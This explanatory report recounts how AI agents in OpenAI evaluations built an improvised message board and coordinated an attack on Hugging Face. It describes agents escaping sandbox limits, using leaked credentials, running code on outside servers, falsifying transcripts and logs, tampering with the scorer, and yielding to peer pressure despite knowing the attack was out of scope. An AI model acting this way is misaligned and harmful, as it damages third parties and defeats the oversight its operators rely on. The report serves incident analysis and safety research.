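# How rule-breaking spreads among AI agents that share a message board

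## Agents, shared channels and norms

An AI agent is a running copy of a language model that pursues a task by using tools over many steps. It may write and run code, search the web or fill in a spreadsheet, and may work for minutes or days. Agents that can read one another's messages share what they know and divide the work, but they can also lead one another to take actions that each of them recognises as forbidden.

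In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to write to one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. Before taking part, many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical.

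### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software and standing instructions around the model, turns it into an agent. The harness passes the task to the model, which writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The transcript is the record of the whole run, including the reasoning, actions and results. Most of the July transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

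The agent's commands run in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that limit which programs a model can run and keep its actions from reaching other systems. In some tasks the agent also has no internet access. Isolation is seldom complete, because agents need software to do their work. OpenAI's sandboxes fetched it from an internal package repository that many agents shared. Any place where one agent can leave text for another to read later may serve as a message board, even if nobody built it for that purpose.

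Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program called the scorer marks each attempt as pass or fail, and training adjusts the model to make the steps in passing attempts more likely. If the scorer checks only the result, training strengthens whatever method produced a passing result.

That makes reward hacking possible, in which an agent gets a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's old example is a boat-racing game in which the agent repeatedly hit the same targets for points and never finished the course. Agents with tools can hack tasks in more elaborate ways. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive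 reward, so training reinforced the behaviour. Most of the hacks OpenAI sees are simpler, such as finding the answers on a public website. The company concedes that the boundary is hard to draw, since a clever shortcut is sometimes exactly what a user wants. The incentive to hack is strongest when a task is broken or impossible, because an agent that has learned not to give up can then pass only in unintended ways.

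A trained model is a set of numbers that an operator can load on many machines, so thousands of copies can run at once. Operators need many copies for testing. The benchmark in the July case, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks, and OpenAI ran agents on it with widely varying limits on how much they could reason before they had to stop, so tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, some of them on identical tasks. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1). The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

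Copies of a model start without knowing what the others are doing, but they have the same habits. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too terse for an outsider to follow, and suggests this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. This similarity also makes it harder to tell whether rule-breaking has spread, because copies that meet the same obstacle may all take the same forbidden step independently, and someone who sees only the totals cannot distinguish that from contagion.

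### Where agents meet

Developers usually give a team of agents a channel because the agents share a task. With OpenAI's collaboration tool, an agent can speed up its work by launching a few subagents, giving them parts of the task and exchanging information with them. In other teams, one agent writes code and another reviews it through the channel. The developer decides who is on the channel and what it is for.

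An open platform brings together agents that have different owners and may have no task in common. One example is Moltbook, a social platform for bots. An article reposted on SoylentNews describes it as a hub where agents exchange data and carry out instructions on one another, largely without human involvement. An agent on such a platform has no good reason to assume that a stranger's request serves the person it works for.

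An unsanctioned channel is a means of communication that the agents' operators did not provide or approve. The agents are supposed to work alone, and nobody has planned what the channel is for. In the cases that OpenAI found in training, one agent would leave a note or file in a shared system, usually to help its own memory. Others found it, inferred that other agents were present, and realised they could use the system to collaborate. They asked for missing files and traded answers to test questions. The operators may not know the channel exists, so they may have no rules for it and nobody reading it.

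Agents seem to need little encouragement to coordinate on a shared board. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a small-scale reconstruction of the July case. Listing a shared board in a single configuration line was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. When the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents that were looking for a key still posted. The researchers had provided the board, so the result doesn't show whether agents would create a channel on their own.

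OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself. It believes that the agents improvised channels because they generalised from training with the official tool, where collaborating helps. If that is right, a model that has learned to collaborate in training may also look for collaborators in a test that it should take alone.

### Norms and peers

A norm is a limit on acceptable behaviour. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) formalises this idea for experiments. The designers state a set of norms *N* in the agents' instructions, and a function *V* returns 0 if an agent's transcript τ satisfies the norms and 1 if it violates them. The paper assumes that such a function exists. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to judge whether an agent violated a norm, and some norms are not written in any instructions. A norm violation is therefore an action outside the rules,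 scope or permissions that an agent received, or against an ethical limit that it recognises. For example, an agent with permission to attack one practice server commits a violation if it attacks a real company's server instead.

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) divides norm handling into the abilities to identify the relevant norm, detect whether conduct complies with it, and decide whether to follow it. Many of the July agents showed the first two when they wrote that the attack was out of scope. Most of them went ahead with it anyway, so ignorance of the rule explains little of their behavior.

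*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes how designers of older multi-agent software wrote norms into it as formal logic. Language-model agents take their norms from ordinary language, so a rule and a message from a peer both reach the model as text, and the model cannot tell from their form which should take priority.

Social psychologists distinguish between descriptive and injunctive norms. A descriptive norm is what an agent sees others do. On a coding team, for example, an agent might see all the others altering the tests so that their programs pass. An injunctive norm is what an agent believes others approve of or demand, as when teammates have made it clear that nobody should touch a shared server without its owner's consent. The two can conflict, for example when instructions forbid cheating but the message board shows many agents doing it.

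*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites research finding that people, who usually follow a rule, become less likely to do so when they see others break it and win approval. The paper reports a similar pattern in AI coding agents. One accepted cheat spread through teams of agents that seldom cheated when working alone, even though every agent's instructions stated the rule. An accepted cheat conveys a norm about what others do, because a peer did it, and a norm about what is approved, because the system let it pass. Behaviour alone can't show which norm influenced the other agents. For this reason, *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should make agents' expectations observable, both the "empirical" ones about what others do and the "normative" ones about what others think is right.

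Peer influence, the broadest of these terms, is any change in an agent's actions caused by what other agents say or do, such as when an agent reads a peer's working script and drops its own approach. The influence can be good or bad. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), one agent's admission of cheating could increase cheating among the others, and one honest agent could reduce it.

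Peer pressure is peer influence that works through urging, commitments, deadlines or the group's expectations rather than through new information. For example, an agent yields to peer pressure when it would have kept working but ends its run early because another agent reminds it of a promise.

Conformity means giving up one's own answer or course of action for the group's. For example, an agent might calculate one figure but report another because all its teammates reported that one. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito et al. (2026) distinguish informational conformity, in which peers serve as evidence about the correct answer, from normative conformity, in which the group's expectations themselves influence the agent. They point out that much of the earlier research on language models used only questions with correct answers, where deferring to the majority may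 be reasonable. Breaking a rule because others break it is different, since the number of violators is no evidence that anyone has lifted the rule.

### What a message does to its reader

A message can inform its readers, instruct them, or show them what others do. Messages on the July board did all three. When an agent posted working login credentials, its readers gained access they had lacked. When another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, a hesitating agent treated this as authorisation. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and, in its words, “peers doing it. We should continue.”

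Information changes what an agent can do but may not change what it is willing to do. The effect of an instruction depends on whether the reader accepts the sender's right to give it. OpenAI found that the July agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took up requests from strangers, though METR did not investigate this.

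Seeing other agents break a rule may influence an agent more than requests or arguments to break it. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa reports an experiment at Check Point that tested an agent working with teammates. The agent broke a rule less often when teammates argued for breaking it, but more often when it saw them abandon the rule. The experiment used one model and scripted teammates, and Check Point sells security products, so the result needs support from other sources.

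*NormGym* (2026) tested whether agents can work out an unfamiliar norm from what happens around them. The agents relied only on their own violations and failed to learn from other agents' violations or compliance. This need not contradict the Check Point and July cases, because Check Point's agent already had the rule in its instructions and the July agents knew the limits of their task. Seeing others break a rule may affect whether an agent follows it, even if it teaches the agent nothing about what the rule is.

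Actual messages combine these functions. When an agent posts that an exploit works, it passes on a technique and shows readers that a peer has already used it. If the agent ends the post with a call for helpers, it also asks readers to join in. It will often be impossible to tell which part of the post influenced a reader.

Agents that join a message board late can still read earlier posts and their replies, whereas a spoken remark reaches only those present. Because a newcomer sees all the earlier activity at once, the group may look larger and more settled to it than it did to the agents who wrote the posts. The newcomer may also be wrong about who wrote what. In July, one agent observed that anyone could post under any name on the shared board.

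Posts also stay on the board after the agents that wrote them stop running, which happens when an agent submits its answer or uses up its budget. In July, failures that reset an agent's working environment also returned its memory to an earlier state, but its messages remained on the board. The agent that had started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer continued the work and began handing out assignments. Some time after 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the first group had devised, although most of that group had stopped running by then.

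## How isolated agents came to share a message board

OpenAI's agents had built an earlier message board in May, two months before the attack in July that involved a later one. They built it during training, on the internal package repository that their sandboxes shared. The repository ran on Artifactory, a commercial product, and was one of the few things an agent could reach outside its own sandbox.

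### Notes for strangers

On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it didn't have. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have a copy, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its chain of thought shows that it thought this was unlikely to work.

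By 13 May, other agents exploring the server had found notes like this one and started to write their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for installing packages that also let them write files, so they did not have to break into anything. The agent that wrote the 12 May note meant it for other agents from the start, whereas some other channels in training grew out of notes that agents had left for themselves.

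Agents first used the board to ask for missing files, but over the following weeks they began trading ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. METR read the transcript of the first agent believed to have obtained those rights. That agent had also found the board and remarked that agents with different tasks were using it to help one another.

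By 4 July, the agents were sending the server so much traffic that it stopped working. The next day, staff investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the server offline, withdrew the shared login from new runs, blocked the route the agents had used, and set up a fresh copy of Artifactory.

### The rebuild and the second board

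METR and the table of events in OpenAI's technical report both date the switch to the rebuilt server to 6 July, and the table gives the time as 01:16 UTC. However, the timeline in OpenAI's blog post lists "Artifactory rebuilt" under 8 July. The earlier date is probably right, because OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July with the rebuilt server in place. The blog entry also covers several other repairs, so 8 July may be the date by which all of them were finished.

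The fresh server held none of the old messages. OpenAI's later blog post calls the loss of the board a side effect of the rebuild and says the leaders handling the incident didn't know the board existed. That account doesn't support the version in Fortune (2026), which reported on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference and said that OpenAI discovered the messages and deliberately took away the agents' ability to post.

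The earliest agents in METR's July records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, some agents were writing to one another through Artifactory again, using a different feature of the server. At about 23:00, one agent started the board that nearly all the others would use.

This agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had to exploit a particular bug in a program, but had worked out that the bug was useless because the program throws away the output it affects. By then it knew that it could create folders on the server, and had noticed many other agents fetching packages from the same place. So it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents looking through that part of the server saw the folder and answered with folders of their own. One of them wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!"

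When PHASEONE10841 received replies, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, not realising that it had started the exchange. It also did not know about the board that had formed a few hours earlier. Agents had therefore invented the channel independently at least twice within a day, so stopping any single agent would probably have made little difference.

OpenAI dates the first message on the new server to 16:01 UTC, about seven hours before METR does. METR reports that PHASEONE10841 spent about seven hours testing what it could do with folders before it wrote its first message, so OpenAI's entry may refer to the first test.

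Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, about 63,000 of them messages. Word of mouth explains only part of this growth. Only 23 new agents posted during the second three hours, and the numbers climbed again when OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations never used the board.

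About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were IM1, and the other 5 per cent were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size. OpenAI had trained IM1 to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things, and never planned to release it. A search for the board's location turned up 1,196 transcripts, of which 122 (about 10 per cent) were Sol's, so Sol was somewhat better represented on the board than in the attack. These shares don't show which model was more inclined to join, because they also depend on how many copies of each model OpenAI was running.

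### What made the board possible

Artifactory does not isolate its users from one another. When an agent fetched a package, it left a trace that other agents could see, so agents could notice one another before any of them tried to send a message. Agents could create folders with only the minimal permissions they needed to install software, so withdrawing the shared login in July did not close the channel. As far as METR understands, Artifactory's designers did not aim to stop users from communicating through it.

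The agents also had a reason to look for outside help. An ExploitGym task asks an agent to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22 per cent of the benchmark, accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks the specified flaw can't be exploited in the intended way, though a task that no model has solved isn't necessarily one of them. An agent stuck on a task that can't be solved as intended would run out of legitimate things to try. It would then often look for other versions of the program or for instructions online, and that search led it to the package server.

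Agents with higher limits on reasoning were also more likely to take part in the board. The highest limits went far beyond what OpenAI's public products allow, and some agents ran for several days. This pattern is hard to separate from the effect of the unsolved tasks, because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one that can't solve it carries on until its budget runs out and so has more time to come across the board.

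Many agents stayed on the board because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not. Agents that already had passing answers spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and that work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

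The agents may also have learned to write to each other during training. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs that produced IM1. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. It also notes that the July agents came from a model trained while the first board was in use. If that model had already learned the habit, wiping the server would not have removed it.

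The habit became more common during training. OpenAI believes it generalised from the official collaboration tool, but this has not been established. The rise would also fit a simpler explanation, in which agents facing broken tasks found that notes from others helped them pass, and training rewarded this whether or not they had ever used the tool. Distinguishing the two would require training a comparable model without the tool. METR could not test either explanation because the agreed scope of its investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

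### The attack, 10 to 13 July

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. It asked on the board whether anyone had credentials that would open the dataset. On the morning of 10 July, an agent that had taken up the search found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and posted them for everyone on the board. METR mentions two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

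For the rest of that day the agents made little progress. They tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets, but Hugging Face sometimes rejected them as bots. At about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, including credentials for the company's production systems. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it. Until then, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. METR found that this share rose to more than 90 per cent over the following hours.

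At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part and roughly 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned the attack. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from having access to a single server process to having administrator access across several of the company's computing clusters.

A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, about 01:30 on 12 July. All eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but it suspects that something outside the agents shut them down, because it saw none of them discussing a point at which many budgets would run out together. The remaining agents kept copying private data and source code until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. By then, according to OpenAI,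 agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Over the next six days, agents gained access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, on 21 July, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on obtaining solutions to the test. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which makes sense if most of them already had a flag and thought it would not count.

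### Early signals

OpenAI staff had seen the first board well before the attack. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using it, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued for another week until the server failed.

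According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. People in the company had identified the board twice, but those who would decide whether to restart the evaluations had not been told. The leaders treated the outage as a break-in. Their repairs limited what agents could do on the server but were not intended to stop the agents from writing to one another. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

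OpenAI also failed to notice the attack while it was happening. It had automated monitors that read agents' chains of thought, but was not running them on these evaluations. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI began to trace the activity to its own agents only after a security alert on 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how the company found out. It asked for some exposed credentials to be revoked and learned that this had already happened, because Hugging Face had replaced them while dealing with the intrusion.

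### The evidence and its limits

Almost all the information about May and June comes from OpenAI. METR saw only one transcript from before the server was wiped. There is an outside check for July. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

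On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could have made the agents look more uniformly involved than they were. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied the 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had the contents of the main board, which held about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. To check how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts recorded a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity, because many had gaps.

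The figures for the size of the board are therefore fairly reliable. The transcripts are less useful for showing what difference the board made, because the larger set consists of agents that came into contact with it and includes no comparison group that had the same tasks but never found it. METR could not run new tests on IM1 because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Every case METR found was an obvious test, but it could not rule out better-hidden falsifications.

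OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased much of the reasoning in the report. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It was conscious of this when making judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but it stands by its main claims.

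The most serious limitation is that people read very little of the material. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators handed most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Those copies produced well over a thousand pages. METR caught some of their errors only after a delay. One copy missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that its own staff would have noticed a lie. Findings that depend on Sol's interpretation, such as why agents joined the attack, therefore deserve less trust than the counts of agents and messages.

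Sol also tended to side with the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had another copy of Sol review the case, that copy suggested the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

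## How the board organised its members

The board began as a list of folder names that any agent could read and add to. It had no accounts, no topics and nobody in charge. Five days later, the agents had adopted names, mailboxes, words for starting and stopping work, and signatures to prove who had written a message. OpenAI's technical report describes a "more structured protocol" that let agents sort their messages, address one another, share tools and resolve conflicts between their actions.

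### Names, replies and files

Agents gave themselves names, often taken from their tasks. METR could eventually trace almost any message to its author, and found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout, despite some mix-ups. Agents also began their messages with "zz". The tool they used to read the list sorted it in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix kept messages at the top. The founder, PHASEONE10841, may have got the idea from an existing entry called "zzhacked".

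A word after the prefix gave the kind of message, such as a question, an answer, an offer or an alert. Many messages ended with instructions for labelling a reply. These labels were enough for agents to hold conversations. In one, an agent asked another for a technique that seemed relevant to its task. The other explained that its technique applied to a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work if it sent the details. By the end of 13 July, METR counted 24,778 messages addressed to or from a named agent, using a strict rule that it suspects missed many more.

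Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but messages sharing information or ideas soon outnumbered them. For the whole period to 13 July, METR counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results, and only 3,810 coordination messages, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. The true share of coordination is probably higher, because METR sorted messages by their opening words and so counted an assignment sent as a reply as information.

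Folder names have a length limit, so agents who wanted to share a file cut it into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as a separate entry. Many agents had scripts to send the pieces and put them back together. METR identified 5,161 files posted up to 13 July. The method was unreliable, and about a quarter of the 5,855 files on the board by 19 July were incomplete or damaged.

Files mattered because agents could use them to share working tools, so readers didn't have to build their own from a description. METR had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol rate messages by how much each reader changed its actions afterwards. The highest-rated post on the board, made at about 17:00 on 9 July, was a bundle of code for a project to replace the programs that agents had to attack with easier ones.

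### Mailboxes

By the evening of 9 July, the list had grown to 14 megabytes, which made it hard to find a reply. At 21:13, an agent called AIC71C created a folder where others could leave messages for it and announced this on the board, but nobody used the folder.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into the same problem and came up with the same solution. Its chain of thought shows that it knew it was departing from the existing convention, and METR believes it did not take the idea from AIC71C. A few minutes after opening its inbox, 23619E tried to write to the inbox of another agent with the same task, but that agent didn't have one. The other agent posted in 23619E's inbox about five hours later and had made its own inbox by 11 July.

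The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after 23619E opened its inbox. Another agent had just created an inbox, and within seven minutes a third agent inspected it, reasoned that a small folder would be easier to read than the full list, and made its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries. METR counted 19,504 messages in mailboxes and similar folders by the end of 13 July.

The agents' reasoning shows that at least two of them had the idea independently and that others then copied it. From the total alone, a reader might conclude that the idea had spread from a single agent.

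### Assignments, holds and vetoes

Agents also had to share things that only one of them could safely change at a time, such as a stored program or a route to the internet. They came to use a few terms to manage this. They called the agent responsible for a job or resource its "owner". They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone or wait, VETO to block a proposal, and GO to authorise an agent to proceed.

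Nobody had given any agent the right to issue these commands, but others often obeyed them. During the attack on Hugging Face, JAN183411 asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data. OpenAI quotes another agent reasoning that it had to respect the hold and could wait for a GO. METR describes an agent that had access to credentials for a cloud service. The agent noted that there were no holds and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face, and it seems to have concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It checked the board's rules even though its original task gave it no reason to touch the credentials.

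Agents also divided the work among themselves. OpenAI found that some looked for security weaknesses, some searched for credentials, and others focused on communication or coordination. It describes agents offering their expertise in exchange for help. METR found a few explicit bargains, including one in which two agents agreed to run the same monitoring process for each other's benefit, but these were a very small minority of the activity. Agents usually shared what they had found without asking for anything in return.

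### Signatures

A command is only useful if readers know who gave it. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Another agent worried that someone might do this on purpose.

An agent called CDA23, which was coordinating much of the remaining work that day, responded by signing its messages. The author signs a message with a secret key, and readers check the signature with a matching public key. CDA23 published its public key at 07:33, and 18 other agents had published theirs by 09:51. METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of the day, 90 of them from CDA23. It believes the main purpose of signing was to let agents prove their identity when they gave a HOLD, GO or VETO. One agent planned to sign only its high-stakes approvals and acknowledgements.

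Agents could use the signatures to check that a message came from the agent that had first claimed a name, but not that this agent had any right to give orders. METR found a case in which an agent appeared to trust a signature without verifying it, acted on the message, and then reported that it had done so with signed authorisation. Most of the agents that had coordinated the attack had stopped running more than a day before the scheme was introduced, so we can learn little from it about how the group worked at its height.

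### PHASEONE[big]

The most influential coordinator in the board's early days arrived on the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the board began. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], where the brackets replace part of the name that OpenAI removed. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit and collaborate, and the founder posted an encoded file of its findings and projects.

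The notes saved PHASEONE[big] some work. For example, it decided not to recheck a piece of source code that its "predecessor" had already inspected. It then reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything". It also noticed that agents were duplicating one another's efforts, and began giving them separate jobs. By about 13:00 that day it had sent 31 assignments, nine of them for research into falsifying the records of agents' actions.

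PHASEONE[big] went on to send hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July and about 5 per cent by 11 July, when it had become less active and other coordinators had emerged around the Hugging Face attack. Its share over all its active periods was about 10 per cent. These figures are uncertain because they compare the results of two ways of identifying assignments.

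PHASEONE[big] also influenced agents it never contacted, because agents that accepted a job from it often passed parts of the job on. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

These numbers don't show how much difference PHASEONE[big] made, since many agents were already working on the projects it organised. One project, which aimed to learn about the scorer, provides better evidence. An agent would leave a program running that could send information to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped. Several agents tried this on the morning of 9 July, but interest then largely faded. PHASEONE[big] revived the project by assigning a series of agents to lead it and telling them to recruit others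 that were close to the end of their budgets. Some of the recruits needed persuading to risk their own tasks.

PHASEONE[big] had less to do with the attack on Hugging Face. As the attack grew, JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among those who assigned agents to different parts of it. PHASEONE[big] also assigned some agents, in case Hugging Face ran the programs that agents had to attack in their tasks. They found no connection, and PHASEONE[big] seemed to drop the idea, though its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget. Hundreds of agents had moved to the attack without a single coordinator telling them to.

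### The aim and the false belief beneath it

Most of the organised work before the attack was meant to make cheating look legitimate to the scorer. Agents could already produce their flags, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Their reasons included the ExploitGym paper and the claim in their instructions that any approach other than exploiting the specified flaw would fail.

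The agents inferred that a model would read their transcripts and look for the first place where the flag appeared. They expected the scorer to reject a flag that an agent had found without solving the task, even if the agent later staged a convincing solution. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen their flag this way, and sometimes warned new arrivals not to look at theirs.

PHASEONE[big] was poisoned, so it wanted both to fake a legitimate solution and to hide what it had already seen. It organised work on three approaches:

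- replacing the target programs with versions that agents could exploit in the required way
- tampering with transcripts and logs
- tampering with the scoring process itself

METR believes these efforts made up most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

The real scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI puts it.

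Given what the agents had read, the belief was reasonable. But the number of agents that held it added little evidence, because they were relying on the same paper and instructions. They also expressed it with varying confidence. A post that OpenAI quotes included only the warning that the flag "may fail" the check, whereas the founder told PHASEONE[big] flatly that the scorer was strict. The handover therefore passed on a mistaken premise along with the useful notes.

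Agents also had difficulty discovering the mistake. The obvious test was to submit a flag and see whether it passed, but an agent stopped running after it submitted and couldn't tell the others what had happened. The project that PHASEONE[big] revived was partly an attempt to get around this by finding out whether the scorer had passed or failed an agent. The successful attempts that METR traced revealed less than that, and METR could not determine how the last one turned out.

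### How well the agents coordinated

Agents sometimes followed their own conventions carefully. In one team, an agent that METR calls B owned a replacement program that the team had stored on OpenAI's package server. The program disappeared, and B stopped responding. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to upload it, because the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. D tested its copy and looked for a precedent. It found that a third agent had once waited a while before stepping in, so it announced a countdown to give others time to object. No agent objected, and D uploaded the copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and agreed not to make changes itself.

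In another case, the same procedure gave almost no protection. An agent made a riskier proposal and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. Other agents would have had to read the board, understand the proposal and reply in that time. None replied, and the agent took their silence as permission.

Agents also broke holds. One agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and probably overloading a queue, but decided to keep obeying the hold. Another had told others to leave its repository alone, then found that somebody had changed it, which meant its next job would run the wrong thing. It blamed "someone reckless or malign", in METR's paraphrase, and planned to reverse the change and post a veto. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs kept blocking a shared queue during the attack and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.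 Agents could not enforce a hold, so they depended on others reading the message and choosing to comply.

The agents were better at correcting one another when they could check claims against events. Their working environments occasionally failed and reset, and they wanted to predict when this would happen, partly because they hoped a reset would load the easier programs they had prepared. Some first blamed a shortage of memory, but dropped the idea when others reported resets without a shortage. On the evening of 9 July, an agent claimed that the resets came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one. The prediction failed, and other agents quickly pointed this out.

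Agents did not always correct mistakes in time. Another agent saw how far apart two large waves of resets were and predicted that the next would follow after a similar interval. It persuaded several others to speed up their plans, but no wave came when it expected. Agents later set up programs that regularly posted reports to the board, so that a break in the reports would show exactly when a reset had happened. METR counted 1,547 of these automatic reports by the end of 13 July.

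METR concludes that the conventions varied in effectiveness, but that in many cases agents seemed to follow them reasonably. It does not estimate how often the conventions worked. METR also worries that the copies of Sol that summarised many of the examples may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The inclusion of failures is some reassurance that the account is not simply flattering, but the examples do not show what was typical.

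### What the group could do that one agent could not

METR judges that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. They built easier versions of many target programs and got them into the package server's storage. They developed tools to falsify new entries in their records, although METR saw no sign that, as of 13 July, they could alter old ones. They also maintained shared internet access and gained administrator rights over the package server.

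Some of this came from having more agents to do the work. But a group can also learn from experiments that end the run of the agent performing them, which would be useless to an agent working alone. Early on 11 July, a recruited agent called URI23816B prepared to report on the scorer in this way, and a dozen or more agents began suggesting contributions or sending files and fixes. After URI23816B submitted its answer, its program sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer, which later agents could use to target their own attempts more precisely. It was still a small result for two days of intermittent work by many agents.

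METR can't tell how difficult the milestones were without further experiments, and it is unsure how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. It also notes that the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer during the period it studied.

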